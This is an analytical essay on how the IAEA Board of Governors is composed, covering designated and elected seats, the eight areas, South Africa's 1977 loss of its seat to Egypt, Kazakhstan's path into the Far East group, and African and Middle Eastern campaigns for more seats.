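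According to the draft record of the debate, Brazil contradicted the chairman's account on the first day by describing the list as a reference for use once the amended text was in force. The next day, governors reviewed a draft of paragraph 17 that already contained the restriction. The restriction could have been read as covering only the items with question marks, so Australia asked for "these criteria" to become "the criteria", and the final report uses that wording. Paragraph 17 is therefore a better guide than the chairman's remark, because the Board approved the paragraph, while the remark was his impression before the discussion began.

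Because the 1999 amendment is still not in force, the list has no formal role in designations. Governors may consult it privately, but no state can require the Board to apply it.

The list would have little force even after the amendment took effect. Russia, Ukraine, France and Australia complained that the words "to be used" in its title, whether in Russian, French or English, sounded too much like an instruction. Paragraph 17 accordingly describes the list as a reference and adds that not every criterion need apply to every state. Canada understood that the Board would not apply the list as a body, which would leave each government free to use it as it liked.

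The governors took more care over the words "most advanced". Under the draft amendment, the Board would have designated members "on the basis of advancement" in nuclear technology, a phrase Canada had introduced in 1997 when it proposed abolishing the group of states that lead the world overall. India asked why the old wording had been dropped and said it preferred the "tried and tested phrase". Russia and the United States agreed, and the Board restored it. The old wording is stricter because it requires comparing states, many of which could claim to be advanced. India, Russia and the United States all held designated seats and had reason to prefer the stricter term, as long as the Board remained free to decide what it meant.

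### A ranking by generating capacity

Generating capacity is the simplest measure that governments have proposed and the easiest to compare with the Board's choices. The agency uses its Power Reactor Information System (PRIS) to record the capacity of every reactor. The table gives approximate capacities in gigawatts at the end of 2024.

| State | Capacity (GW) | Designated for 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
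| United States | 97 | Yes |
| France | 63 | Yes |
| China | 55 | Yes |
| Russia | 27 | Yes |
| South Korea | 26 | No |
| Ukraine | 13 | No |
| Canada | 13 | Yes |
| Japan | 13 | Yes |
| Spain | 7 | No |
| Sweden | 7 | No |
| India | 7 | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 6 | Yes |
| Brazil | 2 | Yes |
| South Africa | 2 | Yes |
| Netherlands | 0.5 | Yes |
| Germany | 0 | Yes |
| Australia | 0 | Yes |

The first ten rows are the top ten. The rows below them show the other designated states and leave out undesignated ones such as the United Arab Emirates. Japan's figure excludes reactors idle since the 2011 Fukushima accident; including them would raise it to about 32 GW and place Japan fourth. Ukraine's figure includes the six reactors at Zaporizhzhia, which Russian forces have occupied since 2022.

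The Board designated six of the top ten, including all of the first four. Some of the mismatch comes from the seats for areas, which Brazil and South Africa would hold under a capacity test too. To separate the effect of these seats from that of the measure of advancement, one can apply all of Article VI with capacity as the only measure. The top ten lie in four areas (North America, Western Europe, Eastern Europe and the Far East), so the Board would have to add one state for each of the other four areas, for a total of 14. South Korea, Ukraine, Spain and Sweden would gain seats, while Britain, Germany and the Netherlands would lose theirs.

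That result could also change easily. Spain, Sweden and India are so close in capacity that one new reactor could move India ahead of Sweden. The ten would then lie in five areas, Sweden would lose its seat, and the number of designated members would fall to thirteen. Under a strict capacity test, the size of the Board could change whenever a reactor opened or closed.

South Korea's omission is the hardest to defend on technical grounds. It has 26 reactors, designs and builds its own, and has exported them, yet it seems never to have held a designated seat. It joined the Board by election in 1957 and 1973, and again in 1977 according to the IAEA's *Election of Members to the Board of Governors*. In 1995, five delegations supported adding a seat for it among the leading states.

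South Korea has no commercial enrichment or reprocessing plants, so it would score lower on the fuel cycle under a broad test. It also shares an area with China and Japan, so it cannot use the rule for unrepresented areas and must displace one of the ten leading states. Ukraine has the same problem in Eastern Europe because of Russia. Canada had such countries in mind in 1999, when it said that ideally the Board would grow by only two or three seats, for states with significant nuclear power programmes that were not regularly on it. Ban Ki-moon, South Korea's governor in that debate and later Secretary-General of the United Nations, hoped that the Board would accept the criteria and indicators without delay if states did not have to meet all of them.

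Germany shut its last three power reactors in April 2023, but the Board designated it again for 2025–26. It would have had no claim under Spain's 1982 formula. Its case is respectable on the expert group's list, because it still enriches uranium, makes reactor fuel, runs research reactors and has long experience of operating and dismantling power plants. The Netherlands has a similar case on a smaller scale, with one power reactor, a large enrichment plant and a substantial share of the world's medical isotope production. Both countries' claims weaken as electricity generation is given more weight. The Board's habit of choosing the same states explains South Korea's exclusion in their favour better than any set of weights its members have agreed.

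Australia has never had a power reactor, but it runs a modern research reactor and mines uranium on a large scale. Article VI counts the production of source materials, so Australia's claim has a firm basis in the text. Australia would be unlikely to reach the world's top ten on any broad measure, but it only has to be the most advanced state in its area, South East Asia and the Pacific. No state in that area has an operating power reactor, so a capacity test would leave all eight states that the chairman's 1997 list placed there tied at zero. Spain's original proposal would have avoided the tie by merging the area with the Far East, where Australia would have had to compete with Japan.

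### Egypt in place of South Africa, 1977

A state that clearly meets the technical test can still lose its seat when a majority objects to it. South Africa had held the designated seat for its area since 1957, but in 1977 the Board gave the seat to Egypt.

The change began at the General Conference in Rio de Janeiro in September 1976, where 24 states sponsored a resolution asking the Board to review South Africa's annual designation. The conference president said he saw no need for a vote, although some members had reservations, and the resolution passed without one, according to the IAEA's *Record of the One Hundred and Ninety-First Plenary Meeting* (1977).

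The resolution itself, the IAEA's *Designation of Members to the Board of Governors* (1976), lists the reasons. The UN General Assembly had condemned apartheid, South Africa's system of racial rule, as a crime against humanity, and the government had persistently violated the principles of the UN Charter. The designation was inconsistent with the views of most of the agency's members. The regime also had no claim to represent Africa's interests in the agency, partly because South Africa and the rest of the continent did not cooperate on the peaceful uses of atomic energy.

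Zaire's delegate, Malu wa Kalenga, put the case more bluntly at the same meeting. He said the agency was giving apartheid "an air of respectability", and that a government that could not represent black South Africans could hardly represent Africa. He also complained that South Africa's prime minister had made thinly veiled threats of nuclear blackmail, and called on the country to sign the NPT.

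None of this bears on whether South Africa was the most advanced state in its area. The sponsors' argument was about representation, and the wording of Article VI is against them. The paragraph on elections calls for "representatives of the area of Africa" and of the other areas. The paragraph on designation only requires a state to be the most advanced in an area where none of the leading states "is located". Under this wording, a state designated for Africa has to be there but does not have to represent it. The sponsors could reply that the seats for areas are meant to represent each part of the world, and that a state at odds with nearly all its neighbours defeats that purpose. That is a serious political argument for changing the rule, or for using the Board's discretion under it, but it is not evidence that Egypt was more technologically advanced than South Africa.

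South Africa was clearly ahead of Egypt in nuclear technology. It was a major uranium producer and had developed its own enrichment method. According to the IAEA's record of the debate, the Director General told the General Conference in 1979 that South Africa had one operating reactor, under agency safeguards since 1965, and two power plants due to start in 1981. Egypt had a small research reactor and no power plant. The scoring system that experts drew on in 1989 goes back to the assessment of 1977, the year Egypt replaced South Africa on the Board, and probably no version of it would have put Egypt ahead.

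The switch also brought another African government onto the Board. Egypt had been elected to a two-year term in September 1976 and had a year left when it moved to the designated seat. The 1977 General Conference elected twelve members instead of the usual eleven. The extra member appears to have been Senegal, which took the same kind of seat Egypt had left.

South Africa's lead in nuclear technology grew while it was off the Board. In the 1980s it opened the continent's only nuclear power station, at Koeberg near Cape Town, and secretly built a small number of nuclear weapons. It later dismantled them, and in 1991 it joined the NPT and accepted full safeguards, according to Polity's *Background on the Role and Activities of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. It held its first democratic election in 1994 and regained the designated seat in 1995. In 1996 Morocco's ambassador told the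 General Conference that the African group had excluded South Africa throughout apartheid and welcomed it back once apartheid ended.

*International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, published by South Africa's foreign ministry (DIRCO), now attributes the designation solely to "the country's advanced nuclear infrastructure". That infrastructure made South Africa the natural choice for Africa in 1995, but the same was true in 1985. By 1995, the country's government and its standing with the rest of the continent had changed.

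Technology therefore determines which states have a plausible claim, and in most years the Board follows it closely enough that nobody contests the outcome. When enough members object to a state for other reasons, the text allows them to choose another. The expert group's list would not have prevented the Board from replacing South Africa with Egypt in 1977, because it is not binding. Its disputed heading on non-proliferation would not have provided a technical-looking reason for the change either, because neither state was then a party to the NPT.

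## Elected seats, the eight areas and the states that belong to none

The General Conference fills the Board's 22 elected seats by area, and nuclear technology is not a formal criterion. A state's chances therefore depend on how many seats its area has and how many other states are waiting for them. Some members of the agency belong to no area group and in practice cannot win an elected seat.

### Twenty fixed seats and two floating seats

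Article VI.A.2 of the IAEA Statute, which covers elections, divides twenty seats among seven of the eight areas and gives none to North America. That area's only two members, Canada and the United States, have relied on designation since 1957. If the Board ever stopped designating one of them, that state could not return by election.

The other two seats float. The Middle East and South Asia (MESA), South East Asia and the Pacific, and the Far East share one of them. Africa, MESA, and South East Asia and the Pacific share the other. The Statute says only that the General Conference must elect "one further member" from each set of areas. In practice the areas take turns, so each holds a floating seat for one two-year term in every six years. On average, that is worth a third of a seat:

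Average elected seats = fixed seats + ⅓ × (floating seats the area shares)

MESA shares both floating seats, so it has 2 + ⅔ = 2⅔ seats. The Board's chairman counted the same way in his 1997 memorandum, reproduced by the IAEA, when he proposed adding "one and one third of an elected seat" for Africa.

The table shows when each area's fixed seats come open.

| Area | Fixed seats | Open in even years | Open in odd years | Average with floating seats |
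|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Western Europe | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Africa | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4⅓ |
| Middle East and South Asia | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2⅔ |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1⅔ |
| Far East | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1⅓ |
| North America | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 10 | 10 | 22 |

One floating seat also comes open each year, bringing the total to eleven. The agency does not announce which new member holds it, but the member's area is easy to identify because it elects one more state than its fixed seats allow. The table below shows that area for seven elections, using the results in IAEA (2021), IAEA (2022), IAEA (2023) and IAEA (2024) and the lists for 2020, 2025 and 2026.

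| Election | Areas sharing the floating seat | Area that took it | New members from that area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Africa, MESA, South East Asia and the Pacific | South East Asia and the Pacific | Malaysia, New Zealand |
| 2021 | MESA, South East Asia and the Pacific, Far East | Far East | South Korea, Viet Nam |
| 2022 | Africa, MESA, South East Asia and the Pacific | MESA | Qatar, Saudi Arabia |
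| 2023 | MESA, South East Asia and the Pacific, Far East | South East Asia and the Pacific | Indonesia |
| 2024 | Africa, MESA, South East Asia and the Pacific | Africa | Egypt, Ghana, Morocco |
| 2025 | MESA, South East Asia and the Pacific, Far East | MESA | Jordan, Saudi Arabia |
| 2026 | Africa, MESA, South East Asia and the Pacific | South East Asia and the Pacific | Malaysia, New Zealand |

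(The conference president's memorandum for the 2022 election, issued by the IAEA, lists the Far East instead of Africa among the areas sharing that year's seat. This looks like a slip, since Africa took the same seat in 2024.)

The order keeps an area's two turns from overlapping. MESA had three elected members from 2022 to 2024, two for the following year, and three again from 2025. If the order holds, the next floating seat will go to the Far East in 2027.

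### How states stay on for longer than one term

The bar on immediate re-election does not apply when a state changes category, so a state can move directly between a floating seat and a fixed one. South Korea won election in both 2021 and 2023. It must have taken the floating seat first and the fixed one second, because the rule would have barred it from holding the Far East's fixed seat twice in a row.

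West European states do something similar with their fourth designated seat, the one that Britain, France and Germany do not hold. Comparing the membership lists with the election results shows that it has recently changed hands every year:

- Switzerland, 2022–23
- Finland, 2023–24
- Belgium, 2024–25
- the Netherlands, 2025–26

Switzerland, Finland and the Netherlands each took the designated seat just after finishing an elected term, and Belgium went straight from the designated seat into an elected one, so all four secured three consecutive years on the Board. No plausible ranking would put a different one of these countries first each year, so the West European states are evidently taking turns, and the Board accepts their choice. Argentina and Brazil alternate in the same way, but switch every two years.

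For these seats, the Board's judgment about who is "most advanced" mostly sets a minimum standard, and the states in each area decide whose turn it is among those that meet it.

### Areas, groups and geography

Article VI lists eight areas. The states that meet in Vienna under the name of an area form a group, which has no standing in the Statute. Before each General Conference, each group decides by its own procedure which of its members should have the seats coming open. At the conference, the presiding officer announces the vacancies, as Rule 83 of the conference's rules of procedure requires, and the delegates vote. When a group has put forward one candidate for each of its seats, the vote only confirms its choices.

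Membership of a group therefore matters a great deal, and nobody outside the group controls it. In its 2023 resolution on sovereign equality, the General Conference acknowledged that the Statute has no procedure for assigning members to areas (IAEA 2023). The Secretariat, the agency's staff, does not assign them either. Mayhew adds that a group has no obligation to accept anyone and may include states from outside its region.

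The areas follow geography only loosely. Mexico counts as Latin American, which leaves North America with two members. The list that the Board's chairman drew up in 1997 put Turkey in Western Europe and Georgia in Eastern Europe. It put the Philippines and Viet Nam in the Far East, but their neighbours Malaysia and Thailand in South East Asia and the Pacific. The chairman wrote that a state's place on the list was "purely for electoral purposes".

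In 2023 Kazakhstan asked the chairs of all eight groups for their membership and found that 17 states, about a tenth of the agency's members, were in none of them. Its list, which appears in the IAEA's *Communication datée du 8 août 2023 reçue de la mission permanente* (2023), contained:

- all five Central Asian states (Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan)
- six Pacific island states (Fiji, Palau, Papua New Guinea, Samoa, Tonga and Vanuatu)
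- Brunei, Cambodia and Laos in South East Asia
- Bahrain, Israel and Nepal

Diplomats call states that belong to none of the eight areas "arealess". None of these states is in Africa or Latin America, where, according to Kazakhstan, the groups admit any IAEA member located in the region. Elsewhere, being located in a region has not guaranteed membership of its group. Oman joined the Middle East and South Asia (MESA) group in 2010, but Bahrain, another Gulf state, still did not belong to it in 2023.

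States that belong to no area have no chance of a seat on the Board. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Achieves a Significant Diplomatic Breakthrough in the IAEA* adds that they cannot nominate candidates for leading posts in the General Conference and the Board, participate fully in key committees or join the regional consultations that shape many decisions.

Mayhew describes arealess states as ineligible for election under Article VI.A.2, but the text gives this only weak support. It requires "representatives of the area" for the fixed seats and "members in" certain areas for the floating ones, and it never mentions groups. The General Conference could arguably decide for itself that Nepal is in South Asia and elect it. In practice the exclusion is firm, and delegates have good reason not to challenge it, because every group's system of turns depends on the others respecting it.

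### Could the Board designate an arealess state?

A state that belongs to no area might still join the Board by designation. Under Article VI.A.1, the Board designates the ten most advanced members regardless of area and considers area only when it adds states to those ten. On this reading, a state with no area could be one of the ten but could not hold an added seat.

The Board's chairman took a stricter view in 1997. He wrote that Article VI rests on the assumption that every member is within an area, and that a state outside all of them would be ineligible to serve on the Board at all. But he was arguing for a list that would give every state an area, and a broader exclusion strengthened his case. The wording better supports the first reading, because its one condition for the ten designated seats does not concern location.

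Designating a state that belongs to no area could enlarge the Board, depending on which state it replaces. The ten leading states probably lie in five of the eight areas now. If an arealess state replaced one of the West Europeans, the other nine would still cover five areas, the Board would add one state from each of the remaining three, and the number of designated seats would stay at thirteen. If it replaced India instead, the other nine would cover only four areas. The Board would then have to add four states, including India as the most advanced member in the Middle East and South Asia, and the number would rise to fourteen.

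The question has had little practical importance because few states outside the eight areas have a serious technical claim. Before it joined a group, Kazakhstan had the best textual argument, because it mines far more uranium than any other country and Article VI counts source materials. But it had no working power reactor and would have struggled to reach the top ten on a broad measure. Israel has advanced nuclear research and, by most accounts, nuclear weapons, but no power reactors. It would also need a majority vote of the Board.

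### Israel and the MESA group

Israel is in the Middle East, but the MESA group has not admitted it. In 1995 Israel submitted a draft resolution on the composition of the regional groups, but the General Conference did not adopt it. The Director General reported on the draft's implications the following May.

At the 1996 General Conference, delegates again failed to agree on a resolution. Instead, the president read out a statement that came out of informal consultations. It reaffirmed the sovereign equality of all members and concluded that each must belong to one of the eight areas. It also asked the Board's chairman to bring specific proposals to the next session. The statement did not name Israel, but Iran and Pakistan objected that it amounted to Israel's draft from the year before.

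Morocco defended the statement, and its ambassador called South Africa's return to the African group after apartheid "a fine example" for Israel to follow in dealing with its neighbours. The example fits the statement badly. If sovereign equality entitles every member to an area, a state does not have to change its policies to earn its place. But the African group required better conduct from South Africa first, which implies that a state's neighbours can decide whether to admit it.

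The chairman, Peter Walker, found no agreement in his consultations but proposed a solution in 1997. His list assigned states to areas by geographical proximity, with Israel in MESA. To make this easier for the group to accept, Israel would tell the Board that it intended to work within MESA and expected the same treatment as other members. The Board would treat the statement as a promise not to seek a seat for four years after the whole package took effect.

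Under the compromise, Israel would have joined the MESA group at once but delayed seeking a seat, so the other members would have kept their turns for the time being. Several governments objected to Israel's presence in the group, and the delay did not address that objection. The package failed, and Arab governments soon set conditions on any list of states by area. The 1999 amendment cannot enter into force without such a list.

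### The argument from sovereign equality

Kazakhstan turned the complaint into a general one. It first raised sovereign equality at the agency in 2021 and brought a resolution to the General Conference in September 2023, with 53 co-sponsors. The speeches in the IAEA's *Record of the Eleventh Meeting* (2023) contain the following argument:

1. Under Article IV.C, the agency is based on the sovereign equality of all its members, who are to enjoy the "rights and benefits resulting from membership".
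2. One of these rights is to stand for election to the Board.
3. In practice a state can use this right only if it belongs to a regional group.
4. Seventeen states belong to none, although they meet the obligations of membership.
5. These states therefore lack a right that other members have, contrary to Article IV.C.
6. The groups should admit them.

The second premise depends on what sovereign equality means. If it meant an equal chance of a seat, designated seats would violate it too. The Philippines came close to saying so in 1988, when it told the Board that "differentiation in membership" could not be justified in a body open to all states. But the Statute contains both Article IV.C and Article VI, so equality under the first has to be compatible with the advantages granted by the second. The arealess states need only the weaker claim that no member should be shut out altogether, which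 fits Article VI well because that article excludes nobody by name.

The last step is harder. Even if all members together owe each state a place in some group, no particular group necessarily owes one to Nepal or Kazakhstan. Each group can agree with the principle and wait for another to act.

Iran, Pakistan and Syria replied that a group decides on new members case by case. Iran proposed three amendments to the resolution, including one to recognize the groups' discretion over their own composition and another to delete the paragraph that welcomed efforts to place all 17 states. Iran objected to a list of countries that groups would have to accept or reject as a whole. No speaker mentioned Israel, but it was one of the 17 states on the list.

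The reply has some force, because Article VI calls the holders of fixed seats "representatives" of their area, and the states being represented can reasonably expect a say in who their colleagues are. That would settle the matter if the groups were only for discussion, but they also control access to seats that the Statute created for members of the agency, a power the Statute never gave them. A group that uses this power to keep a state off the Board indefinitely should at least have to give a reason. Several groups had left applications unanswered.

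The conference rejected all three amendments, none of which received more than three votes. It then adopted the resolution by 99 votes to 2, with 16 abstentions. Syria voted against it, and Iran presumably did too. Pakistan abstained because it wanted a decision by consensus.

The resolution changed less than its wide margin might suggest, because it only "encourages" the groups to show flexibility. Pakistan and Syria maintained that the real solution was to bring the 1999 amendment into force. India disagreed and pointed to Oman, which had joined MESA without it. Later events support India, since the number of states without an area had fallen to 12 by September 2026 with the amendment still not in force. In the Government of Kazakhstan's *IAEA Board of Governors Supports Kazakhstan’s Efforts to Promote the Principle*, Kazakhstan's ambassador credits the resolution for the drop and names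 Bahrain and Brunei among the states that found a group. The resolution probably helped, but the groups still admitted states one at a time, as Iran and Pakistan had wanted.

### Two proposals from the Group of Friends

The 2023 resolution also welcomed a new Group of Friends of Arealess States, an informal body of governments trying to find places for those states. Mayhew describes two of the group's papers.

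The one written under Slovenia's chairmanship proposed an area for each of the 17 states:

| Proposed area | States |
|---|---|
| South East Asia and the Pacific | Brunei, Fiji, Palau, Papua New Guinea, Samoa, Tonga, Vanuatu |
| Far East | Cambodia, Kyrgyzstan, Laos |
| Middle East and South Asia | Bahrain, Nepal, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan |
| Eastern Europe | Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan |
| Western Europe | Israel |

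Putting Israel in Western Europe would have avoided the dispute in MESA and matched its place at the UN in New York, where it belongs to the group of Western European and other states. It would also have tested European Union members' support for the resolution, which all of them had co-sponsored, because many belong to the group that would have had to admit Israel.

The other paper, from November 2024, when Argentina was in the chair, proposed a way for a state in none of the eight areas to hold a seat without joining a regional group. If a group had left the state's application to join unanswered, it would give up one of its elected seats once, and the applicant could fill it. But a group could avoid this by rejecting the application. The Statute also requires fixed seats to go to representatives of the area, so the applicant would have had to count as one for two years, which the group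 had declined to accept.

Neither proposal won much support. Cambodia later joined the Far East group, as the first paper had suggested, but so did Kazakhstan, which that paper had placed in Eastern Europe.

### How Kazakhstan joined the Far East group

By 2025 Kazakhstan had been assigned on paper to two areas, MESA in 1997 and Eastern Europe in the Group of Friends' proposal, but it belonged to neither. In 2021 it told the General Conference that it had been trying to join a group for thirty years. Since 2009 it had concentrated on joining the Far East, whose largest member, China, is its neighbour.

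Kazakhstan gave its side of the negotiations in June 2025, in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Kazakhstan* (2025). China, Japan, Mongolia and Viet Nam had supported its accession in writing. The Philippines had expressed support at a meeting of foreign ministers in 2021 but had done nothing further. South Korea had promised support in two joint statements by the countries' presidents, the second time on condition that accession did not affect South Korea's own status on the Board. Kazakhstan applied formally in May 2024. Four months later Mongolia, as the group's chair, replied that the evaluation was continuing, and Kazakhstan heard nothing more.

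The number of seats makes South Korea's condition easy to understand. China and Japan are regularly designated, so the group's other members share the elected seats, which amount to four two-year terms every six years. Before Kazakhstan joined, five members shared these terms, and with equal turns each would have served once every seven and a half years. With six members, the interval rises to nine years. South Korea had more to lose than the others because it had been getting more than an equal share, with two of the four terms that began between 2021 and 2025.

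Kazakhstan ended its paper by reserving the right to nominate itself for the Board. Just before the General Conference in September 2025, it announced that it would stand against the Philippines for the Far East's only open seat. A vote would have moved the decision from the seven states in the group to the whole conference, which had backed Kazakhstan's resolution two years earlier. Delegates would also have had to decide whether a state that belongs to no area could stand at all. Some governments feared that the contest would disrupt the session.

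Negotiators agreed, partly on the floor of the plenary hall, that Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan would join the Far East group unless a member objected before the Board met in November. Kazakhstan reportedly asked to be considered separately from Kyrgyzstan, and Mayhew suggests that the aim was to make any refusal specific and fairly public. The Philippines won the seat on 19 September.

No objection kept Kazakhstan out of the Far East group. The Board heard of its admission on 21 November, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Gains Seat in IAEA’s Far East Regional Group*. The Government of Kazakhstan called the country the group's eighth member and listed the other seven, which did not include Kyrgyzstan.

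The threat of a contested election probably persuaded the group in the end, since the resolution and years of lobbying had not been enough. Few of the remaining states without an area could copy this approach. Kazakhstan had the support of most of the group, diplomats who could campaign for years, and a uranium industry that gave other governments a reason to stay on good terms with it. Tonga and Vanuatu have little of this. Israel has capable diplomats, but some governments in its region object to its presence on principle.

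Kazakhstan has not yet gained a seat through its membership of the Far East area. None of the eleven states that the General Conference elected in September 2026, as reported by 第一财经, was from the Far East, because the area's fixed seat opens only in odd years. Kazakhstan's first opportunity is in September 2027, when the Philippines' term ends and the Far East should also have its turn at the floating seat.

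South Korea's delegate warned in 2023 that finding groups for the states that belong to no area would solve only half the problem. Each state admitted to a group shares that group's existing seats, so the other members wait longer for a seat unless the Board grows.

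## African and Middle Eastern objections to the Board's composition

African and Middle Eastern governments have made three complaints about the Board: their areas have too few elected seats, the designated members form a privileged class, and the Board includes a smaller share of member states as the agency grows. Each complaint needs its own remedy, because extra seats for the two areas would not change the designated members' privileges, and abolishing designation would not by itself enlarge the Board.

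### One area for Africa and the Middle East

Burma told the UN General Assembly in 1954 that it regretted that nobody had called on Asia or Latin America to help organize the new agency. By 1955, Syria, Liberia, Indonesia, India and Israel were among the governments asking for more seats for the "have-nots", according to Bechhoefer and Stein. Indonesia's delegate warned against repeating the industrial revolution's division between countries that made goods and countries that supplied raw materials.

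South Africa was the only African state among the twelve that wrote the draft Statute, and no Middle Eastern state took part. The draft put Africa and the Middle East in a single area. Most of Africa was still under colonial rule, and Ghana's delegate recalled in 1969 that the continent "had been all but non-existent for the rest of the world" until about 1957. South Africa was the obvious choice for the area's designated seat, so every other state in the area would have to be elected to join the Board. The draft provided for ten elected seats, one for each of seven areas and three open to any area.

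Mayhew recounts two proposals to improve on this at the New York conference in the autumn of 1956. Liberia wanted to split the area so that Africa and the Middle East would each be guaranteed an elected seat. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria accepted the single area but wanted the Statute to guarantee it two of the ten elected seats. Mexico said Latin America would then ask for a guarantee of its own. Both proposals failed, the second on a tied vote, according to South Africa's later account.

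Mexico's warning became the standard reply to such requests. In 1977 the Soviet Union said that more seats for Africa and the Middle East could start "a chain reaction" among other areas. The prediction was realistic, because Latin America had obtained a matching guarantee in 1961. But the consequences of adding seats do not show whether the original distribution was fair.

### The lost elections of 1957, 1961 and 1962

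South Africa told the Board in 1961 that the twelve drafting states had reached an understanding that two of the three unassigned seats would go to Latin America and one to Africa and the Middle East. The understanding was unwritten, and South Africa acknowledged that not every government was committed to it. Other members denied that any such "gentlemen's agreement" existed.

The first election, in October 1957, gave African and Middle Eastern states reason to feel cheated. Egypt won the area's one guaranteed seat, but Morocco, its candidate for an unassigned seat, lost to Guatemala, Peru and Turkey. Latin America therefore received both seats it was supposed to get under the understanding, while Africa and the Middle East did not receive theirs. The result does not prove that the understanding existed, but South Africa was in a position to know and had little to gain from inventing it,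 because it already sat on the Board by designation.

In 1960 the General Conference asked the Board to draft an amendment to improve the representation of Africa and the Middle East, and a year later it approved an amendment by acclamation. At the same session it again failed to elect an African state, although there was an African candidate. India's governor called this "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly". The two decisions were less contradictory than he implied, because the amendment added seats without taking any from other states, while electing the African candidate would have meant rejecting another government's candidate.

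As a stopgap, Britain proposed that two African states take part in the Board's work with all the rights of members except the vote. Some governors called this "second-class membership", but nobody voted against it, and Ghana and Tunisia accepted the invitation. They took their places after the 1962 General Conference, which had again elected no African state to the Board. By then every elected member had won its seat in 1961 or 1962, so South Africa was the only African state with a vote on the Board.

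The complaint about elected seats was strongest in these years. Its opponents could correctly say that no binding promise existed, but the lack of one was also the best argument for putting it into the Statute.

### The amendments of 1961 and 1970

The Board considered several remedies in 1961. South Africa proposed raising the number of elected seats from ten to twelve and promising two of them to Africa and the Middle East. Argentina preferred adding two designated seats, one for Africa and the Middle East and one for Latin America. The Soviet Union wanted to replace the Board's existing composition with an equal division of seats among socialist, capitalist and neutral states, but it made no formal proposal.

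Iraq and Mexico then combined their areas' interests in a joint text, which also created twelve elected seats but guaranteed three to Africa and the Middle East and three to Latin America. Every member of the Board except Argentina said it would vote in favour, Canada "without enthusiasm". The amendment came into force in early 1963. That September, the Congo, Iran and Morocco held the three seats for Africa and the Middle East, which the disputed understanding had failed to secure in five years.

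The next revision came after the NPT, which was expected to extend the agency's inspections to many more countries, opened for signature in 1968. That year, a UN conference of states without nuclear weapons recommended that the Board reflect "a broad spectrum of the developing countries". Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, proposed a Board of 31, with 12 seats for Asia and Africa and only four reserved for states with nuclear weapons. Most governments preferred a plan based on an Italian draft, which kept designation and enlarged the Board from 25 members to 34. The General Conference approved it on 28 September 1970 by 54 votes to 9, with 13 abstentions.

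This amendment, in force from 1973, made Africa a separate area with four elected seats. It combined the Middle East and South Asia into a new area, MESA, with two elected seats. It also created the two floating seats that these areas take turns filling.

Africa had therefore won the separate area that Liberia had asked for in 1956, but its share of the Board hardly changed. Before the amendment, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia together held six of the 25 seats, or 24%, including the designated seats of South Africa and India. Afterwards they held nine of 34 on average, or 26%. Nigeria's governor counted five new seats for Latin America, Western Europe and Eastern Europe, which had added six members since 1963, and three for Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, which had added sixteen.

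### The case for more seats in 1977

In 1977 Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan proposed three more elected seats for Africa and two for the Middle East and South Asia, which would have enlarged the Board to 39 members. They supported the proposal with a comparison of the areas, which the IAEA circulated with it. The last column shows what the new seats would have changed.

| Area | Members in 1977 | Average seats, designated and elected | Seats as a share of members | Share under the proposal |
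|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 2 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Far East | 6 | 2⅓ | 39% | 39% |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | 7 | 2⅔ | 38% | 38% |
| Eastern Europe | 11 | 4 | 36% | 36% |
| Western Europe | 23 | 8 | 35% | 35% |
| Latin America | 19 | 6 | 32% | 32% |
| Middle East and South Asia | 16 | 3⅔ | 23% | 35% |
| Africa | 25 | 5⅓ | 21% | 33% |
| All areas | 109 | 34 | 31% | 36% |

Africa had 23% of the agency's members but about 15% of the Board's seats. The Middle East and South Asia (MESA) had 15% of the members and about 10% of the seats.

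Pakistan's governor also worked out how long states had to wait. Leaving aside the designated members, 39 states in the two areas competed for seven elected seats, while 58 states elsewhere competed for fifteen. He put the average interval at over nine years in Africa and MESA and less than six elsewhere. He did not show his working, but the figures match the time a state would spend off the Board between two-year terms if all took equal turns:

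Years between terms = 2 × (states ÷ seats) − 2

The result is 9.1 years for Africa and MESA (2 × (39 ÷ 7) − 2) and 5.7 years for the other areas (2 × (58 ÷ 15) − 2).

The sponsors kept the request narrow because they needed other areas' votes. An amendment needs a two-thirds majority, and Africa and MESA had only 41 of the agency's 110 members by that September. The sponsors did not ask any area to give up a seat, and Pakistan said they "preferred not to impugn" the privilege of designation.

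They also cited their importance to energy. Pakistan pointed out that seven members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organization, belonged to the two areas, and that Iran, Iraq, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia were all starting substantial nuclear programmes without a seat on the Board. Niger's delegate said it would be absurd if areas that included "the principal producers of uranium" could not make themselves heard on the Board, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Fifth Meeting* (1978). This was an overstatement, since the United States and Canada mined more uranium than any African state. Article VI also counts source materials towards designation but not towards elected seats, so Niger's uranium would have been a better argument for designating Niger than for electing more African states.

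Few opponents disputed the figures. Belgium conceded that the distribution of seats was slightly unfavourable to Africa and to the Middle East and South Asia (MESA) but wanted to keep it. The Soviet Union called it equitable because the two areas held a quarter of the seats, although by then they had 37% of the members.

### Technical advancement and money

The United States rejected the idea that seats on a fair Board would match each area's membership. Its delegate said that equity also depended on advancement in nuclear technology (including electricity generation, research and uranium mining) and on financial support for the agency. Fourteen Board members, from North America, Western Europe and Eastern Europe, paid more than 80% of the assessed contributions. He added that some states with important nuclear programmes had fewer chances to serve than states with almost no programme.

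Bangladesh replied that the Americans had found "a new definition of equitable geographical distribution", and that Western democracies did not base representation on wealth. Argentina made the stronger objection that the Statute already gives technologically advanced states designated seats, so technology should not count again when the conference distributes the elected seats.

The text of Article VI supports Argentina's position. Its paragraph on elections mentions only one consideration, "equitable representation on the Board as a whole" of the members in each area, and nothing in the article supports the American argument about money. Because the phrase covers the whole Board, it suggests that elected seats should compensate areas that have few designated ones. In 1977 Western Europe had four designated members and four elected ones, while Africa, with more states, had one designated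 member and an average of 4⅓ elected ones.

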